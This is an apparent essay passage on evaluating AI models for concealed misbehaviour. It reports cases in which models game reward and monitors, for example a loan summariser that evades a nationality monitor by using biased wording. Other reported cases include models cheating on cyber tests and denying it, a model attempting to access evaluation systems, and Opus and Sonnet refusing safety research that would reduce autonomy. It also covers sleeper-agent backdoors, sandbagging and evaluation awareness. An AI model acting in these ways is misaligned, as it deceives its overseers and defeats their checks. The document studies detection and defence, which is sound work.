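In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues on loan applications. One copy of a language model summarised each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. The researchers deliberately rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, and used a monitor to penalise any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still biased the decisions.

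The monitor checked for a sign of harm, the mention of nationality, but the harm itself was in the decisions. A developer could have measured it by submitting pairs of applications identical except for nationality and comparing the outcomes. Rewording the summaries would not have helped the model pass this test unless it also made the decisions fairer.

A model's account of its own conduct is another sign that may not match its behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cyber tasks set by UK AISI, and that most would not admit it when asked. When peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the grader was faulty. The code showed that the model had used slightly different numbers from the ones it claimed,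 and that the difference mattered.

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes another case, in which a setup error made a cyber test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. Attempted access triggers this kind of alert regardless of how the model explains it.

Consequences are easy to check when a program either works or doesn't, but much harder to check for advice or research, where a bad result may take months to appear and have many possible causes. Some consequences are too serious to wait for, so evaluators have to stage them in a closed environment, which the model may recognise as a test. Once training rewards a measured consequence, the model can also learn to game the measurement, as the evolved program did when it deleted the files of correct answers.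 Checking consequences still makes concealment harder, because faking a result usually takes more than dropping a word from a summary.

### Varying one cue at a time

Malware analysts have long dealt with programs that behave harmlessly when they detect that someone is studying them. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) draw on this experience to argue that if an AI system can observe the conditions of its evaluation, those conditions are part of its input, and it may adapt to them. The system doesn't have to be hostile, or even have stable goals, for this to happen.

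One recommendation is to run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. If a model breaks a rule in 40 per cent of runs in one version and never in the other four, the average is 8 per cent, which hides the high rate in that one version. The worst of many results can be bad by chance, so evaluators should repeat that version with fresh runs before relying on the result.

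Ferrara proposes a more systematic procedure, Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing, for finding which cue a model responds to. The evaluator keeps the task the same and changes one of five kinds of possible test cue at a time. The rates in the table are invented.

| What the evaluator changes | Example | Runs in which the model breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The standard test | 2% |
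| Pattern of the prompt | Ordinary prose replaces a multiple-choice layout | 3% |
| Technical information | A different system prompt or route for the request | 2% |
| Apparent identity of the user | An office worker replaces a researcher | 2% |
| Source of the material | Fresh material replaces well-known test questions | 4% |
| Signs of oversight | The evaluator removes mentions of monitoring | 19% |

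This model seems to behave better when signs of oversight are present. A model whose behaviour doesn't depend on those signs should show only small differences in every row. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can run it on a commercial model. peralice changed a single cue on a small scale by adding a line about a benchmark.

Ferrara has proposed this procedure but not yet tested it. It would miss any cue outside the five kinds it covers, and it can show that a behaviour depends on a cue without explaining what inside the model produces that dependence. Changing the cue may also change the task; fresh material, for example, might be harder. Language models often react to trivial changes in wording, so the evaluator first has to measure how much the results vary when nothing relevant has changed.

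Changing one cue at a time has another weakness. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a prompt contains either a multiple-choice layout or a mention of monitoring. If a test contains both, removing one doesn't change the behaviour, so the evaluator finds nothing. Adding single cues to an ordinary task would reveal the effect, but would miss a model that behaves well only when both cues are present. An evaluator can use both methods, or test all 32 combinations of the five kinds of cue, which takes many more runs.

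### Keeping the features secret

Varied tests give less protection if a model can learn the variations in advance, just as a prinia's egg signature would protect its nest less if cuckoo finches could match their eggs to it. An evaluator can therefore withhold the questions, the features the detector uses and the threshold, and report only whether the model passed. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, while a list of failed questions gives far more to the developer and to any training that uses the list.

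However, a developer who learns only that a model failed a secret test can't find the cause, and outside researchers can't tell whether the test is any good. One compromise is for an independent body to hold the test and publish it once it is retired.

Varying a test or keeping it secret does not stop its results from influencing selection. Ofria's organisms had no knowledge of his test, but they still evolved a way past it after he randomised the inputs. In Eicher's simulation, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs achieved little unless the evaluators also got better at telling harmful beliefs from harmless ones. New questions that measure the same inadequate sign mostly delay concealment.

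### Tests that resemble deployment

If a model can't tell a test from ordinary use, it can't behave differently in the two. UK AISI tried to build tests of this kind for research sabotage, in which an AI assistant secretly does safety research badly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

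Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and computer systems that another model deals with. Petri's scenes were often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. For a new simulator, they studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, communicates with the model behind it, and copied its tools and instructions. They then gave models pairs of transcripts, one from the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code and one from a simulation of similar work, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the new simulator and the original Petri, it judged the new one less test-like in 74 per cent of pairs.

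However, the sabotage scenarios were still easy to tell from everyday use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from a fake-looking environment from suspicion that comes from the task. Better simulation reduces the first kind, but the second is harder to avoid because a request to change an AI model's values is sensitive however realistic the setting. This second kind distorts the test less if the model will meet the same requests in real use, since it should be about as suspicious of them then. In the earlier formula for how far a test understates misbehaviour, $s_T$ would then equal $s_U$, and the difference would disappear.

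The institute found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models. An automatic grader flagged a few conversations, but people reviewed some of them and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part, for example when the research would make a model less autonomous. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

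The simulator also selected among versions of a conversation. When the model under test refused or voiced suspicion, the model running the test could go back and try a different approach. The final version might therefore be one in which the model under test had no suspicion, or one in which its suspicion wasn't visible. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility but expect the effect to be small for current models, because the simulator searched so little. They also reported results averaged over all versions of a conversation, which avoids much of the problem. A more extensive search for conversations without visible suspicion would select for hidden suspicion.

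Another way to make a test realistic is to reuse real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations from an earlier model's users, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each one unchanged and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI now uses this method in its safety reviews to supplement targeted tests, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The Decoder reports that the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time in tests with GPT-5 models, and also uncovered hidden misbehaviour.

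Predicting whether a fault will become more or less common is easier than estimating how common it will be. The old conversations also come from people using an older model, so they can't include things people will try only once a model is more capable. Replaying a single reply also can't show where a long task would have led.

Realistic tests can be dangerous too, as Mythos 5's attack on a real maintainer showed. Aonzo and colleagues suggest giving an agent interfaces like the real ones while blocking any action that can't be undone. If the agent notices the block, the test becomes less realistic, but the added safety will usually justify that.

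Hiding a test's purpose may also matter more than hiding that it is a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, only information about the purpose significantly changed agents' behaviour. An evaluator with limited time might do better to remove clues to the objective than to make every file name realistic.

### Reducing the reward for the behaviour

All the precautions so far make hiding harder, but developers can also reduce the benefit that the behaviour brings. In the three-type model's example, where this benefit was 0.3, concealed types spread if the test caught fewer than 20 per cent of them. Reducing the benefit to 0.1 lowers this limit to about 5 per cent, so a much weaker test is enough to stop them spreading. If the benefit is smaller than the disadvantage of hiding, concealed types die out even if the test never catches any.

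In practice, this means finding training tasks that reward misbehaviour more than honest work. A developer can remove tasks that have no honest solution, or give credit for reporting that a task can't be done. In the misconfigured cyber test, no honest attempt could succeed, and UK AISI calls the result a particularly stark case of cheating. One incident can't show that the impossible task caused the model to persist, but a training task like it would reward only models that cheated.

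In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, better detection and a stronger KL penalty reduced lying, but the low-cost reviewers still preferred lies they didn't notice. Giving those reviewers the background facts would have addressed the cause, but it would have cost more. Companies face the same trade-off when an assistant that skips safety checks finishes more jobs, because they have to either accept slower work or pay someone to notice the skipped checks.

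Sometimes the test itself creates a reward for concealment. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities leads to restrictions, a model that scores low avoids them. Scoring low on purpose is called sandbagging. A developer can't remove this reward without giving up the restrictions, which are the reason for the test.

### Correcting the cause of a failure

Discarding a model that fails doesn't remove the cause of the fault. The next version is likely to have the same fault, and the retry calculation applies. Training the model until it passes is riskier still, because the easiest change may only hide the fault.

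Ferrara describes experiments, published in 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a different year in the prompt. The misbehaviour survived later safety training. Training on prompts meant to provoke it could even make it harder to detect instead of removing it. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to misbehave, the experiments are evidence of how well such behaviour resists retraining, but not of how often it arises.

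In the invented case of the coding assistant that copied customers' files to an outside server, the team looks for what rewarded the copying in training instead of penalising the flagged transfers. It finds a set of backup exercises that gave full marks for any copy, wherever it went. It corrects the marking and retrains from a version that predates the fault. To check the diagnosis, it does two small training runs, one with the old marking and one with the new. If the copying appears only under the old marking, the team has probably found the cause. If it appears under both, something else is responsible. Colleagues who haven't seen the failed tasks then write new tasks for the final test.

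This takes longer than applying a penalty and may mean throwing away months of training. Often the team won't find a single cause, because many parts of the training contributed a little. Even then, discarding the version is better than training against the detector, provided the team counts its attempts and changes something substantial between them.

### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI and its partners tested whether investigators could find models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless. To mislead the investigators, the red team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as switching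 languages or overusing double negatives.

The investigators, or "blue team", had 160 hours between them to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right.

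Sandbagging models were hardest to catch when the red team had trained them to copy a weaker model's answers. Earlier sandbaggers had learned from instructions to do badly, and their mistakes were easier to recognise. Copying a real weaker model is mimicry in the strict sense, like a harmless insect resembling a wasp. Detectors that read the models' activations worked better than reading transcripts, but odd habits in the models set off false alarms.

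Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer from the test, every sandbagger performed at its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on other tests, or against refusals, did not reliably restore the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct answers from the same test, even if they can't tell whether the models are sandbagging.

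This kind of retraining differs from training against a detector because a correct answer demonstrates the ability itself, so a model that learns to give such answers has less room to hide it. But the method needs correct answers, which evaluators may not have for open-ended research. It also uses part of the test for training, so evaluators have to score the model on other questions. A password is a simple lock, and a single demonstration might not unlock a model that reasons about why it should do badly. The game had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of investigators, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

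### Validating a detector without known cases

The blue team's verdicts could be checked because the red team had built the sandbaggers. Evaluators of ordinary models can't check their verdicts this way. UK AISI studied ten detection methods in the game, but *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that a search of its past test records found no open signs of sandbagging, only some refusals and remarks about being tested. This is reassuring about the models if sandbagging would have left visible signs, but it also leaves no naturally occurring cases on which to test a detector.

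Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the lack of confidently labelled examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect can't stop its body from deceiving birds, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, but a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. To decide which of these a model resembles, researchers have to change what it believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour adapts.

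Other labels are uncertain too. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so that a statement contradicting its earlier answers is sincere in the new context. A detector that scores well on such examples might be detecting role-play.

Researchers can partly get around this problem in three ways. They can look for statements that a model believes to be false, without considering its motives, though they still have to establish what it believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025 but doubt it will be a complete solution later. Researchers can also build deceptive models, as the red team did, and hope that a detector that works on these also works on others.

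Smith and colleagues leave reflexive deception aside because, they say, developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and train it away. This is too optimistic when selection has already hidden the behaviour from the measurements. The loan model's summaries got past its monitor even though the model may have had no plan to fool it. An evaluator needs to catch reflexive deception as well as deliberate deception, and a detector of intentions might miss the reflexive kind.

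Even good labels are of limited use if there are only a few of them. A detector that caught both of two known sandbaggers could still have a true positive rate as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it caught all of 30 known cases, the lower limit would be about 90 per cent, but only for cases like those 30. UK AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand, which are presumably easier to spot than other cheating, and it treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

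Evaluators could estimate how many cases of cheating they miss by borrowing a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose a monitor finds 60 cases in a set of runs, and reviewers who haven't seen its results find 40, of which 24 are also on the monitor's list. The monitor caught 24 of the reviewers' 40 cases, or 60 per cent. If it catches the same share of all cases, there are about 100 in total. The two searches found 76 different cases between them, so they missed about 24. This estimate assumes that a case missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both searches will tend to miss well-hidden cases, so the real total is probably higher.
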